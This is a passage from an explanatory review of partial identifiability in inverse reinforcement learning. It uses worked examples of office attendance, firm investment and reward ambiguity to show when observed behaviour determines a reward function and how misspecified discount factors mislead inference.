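One expert can be enough to identify the reward if she has a known deadline. On her last day, the worker has no future to consider, so after a day at home she goes to the office 73 per cent of the time under the original reward and 99.995 per cent under the shaped one. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour observed until a known end determines the reward, up to a constant, if the reward doesn't change over time. The observer must also know the final reward, and the agent must be able to reach every state and sufficiently vary how long she spends in each.

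A reward function cannot be fully determined from any number of experts if the state includes something that evolves on its own, such as the weather. A bonus for sunny days changes nobody's decisions, whatever their discount factor, so observing those decisions cannot reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove this in general and illustrate it with a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With two such firms, identifying the reward required a matrix with 800 columns to have rank 799, but its rank was 552.

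In the same model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. With this assumption, the behaviour of the two firms determined all three weights exactly, leaving no unknown constant in the reward, because no weighted sum of these quantities is constant.

### Wrong assumptions about the agent

These results assume that the observer knows the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) treats them as unknown. In its main tests, only the true discount factors could reproduce the experts' behaviour. In a toy problem with only two experts, however, every guessed pair of discount factors had a reward function that fitted the experts' behaviour perfectly, and about 40 per cent of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks.

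An analyst who assumes the wrong discount factors can fit behaviour perfectly and still infer the wrong reward. Suppose two workers share a reward function, and one goes to the office 73 per cent of the time and the other 99.3 per cent. If their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5 respectively, the reward for switching from home to the office is 10, with the reward for staying at home set to 0. If the analyst assumes 0.9 and 0.7 instead, the fit is also perfect, but the inferred reward for switching is 19.

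Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that even a mild error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose an analyst observes only the first worker and assumes a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9. A reward of −94 for switching to the office, 6 for staying there and 100 for going home fits her behaviour, because a visit is then worth −94 + 0.95 × 100 = 1. At her true discount factor a visit is worth −4, so this reward predicts that she would go to the office 2 per cent of the time. The error is large because the potential can be as large as we like, and any mistake in γ is multiplied by it.

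People may not have a single discount factor. Much evidence suggests that they discount hyperbolically, meaning steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that if two discount functions differ at the first step, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under one discount function but different behaviour under the other.

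The link between rewards and choices is an assumption. If the worker disliked the office but tended to pick the worse of two options, she would also go there 73 per cent of the time. An analyst could try to learn this link from the same behaviour, but Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that such a method always admits degenerate solutions, even if it gives more weight to simple explanations.

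A second worker provides a partial check, because two workers give four probabilities and the reward has only three unknown numbers besides the constant. If no reward fits all four probabilities, either the workers have different rewards or the model of their choices is wrong.

### Acting when the reward stays ambiguous

Ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. An employer predicting next month's office attendance under unchanged conditions can use either the original or the shaped reward. Skalse and colleagues show that if the environment stays the same, most sources of data are enough to find an optimal policy. Noiseless comparisons between stretches of behaviour are an exception, because they reveal which stretch has the higher reward, but not always by how much, and the size of the difference matters when an action has uncertain results.

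Rolland and colleagues extend this argument to new environments. If observing an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward further, every reward that fits the existing experts gives optimal behaviour there. They tested this on a grid with wind that actions do not affect. The reward was never fully identifiable, and experts beyond the fourth did not narrow it down further. But the reward inferred from four experts, each with a different wind pattern, gave the optimal policy for new patterns. The reward inferred from the two firms likewise gave the optimal investment policy for a third, although chance affected the third firm's productivity far more than theirs.

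The ambiguity matters under other changes of environment. If the worker's team started coming in on 90 per cent of days, a reward of 1 for every office day would still predict that she goes in 73 per cent of the time, while a reward of 2 for days with the team would predict 86 per cent. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if the reward may depend on chance outcomes, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can have any average value in the new one for every action whose outcome probabilities change. Tolerating the ambiguity also doesn't help someone who wants to know what a person values, which is the use that Skalse and Abate mainly have in mind.

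Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a method for cases where the rewards that fit the data imply different actions or estimates. The method considers all of these rewards and chooses the action or estimate whose largest possible loss is smallest, whereas most algorithms pick one reward and act as if it were true. It also reports that loss, so a user can decide whether to collect more data first.

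In one example, a person called Alice values three kinds of object on a simulated road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how much more she would gain from always steering right than from always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, left a set of possible rewards for which the answer ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The method chose the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Since the range includes both negative and positive values, the feedback did not determine which way of steering Alice would prefer.
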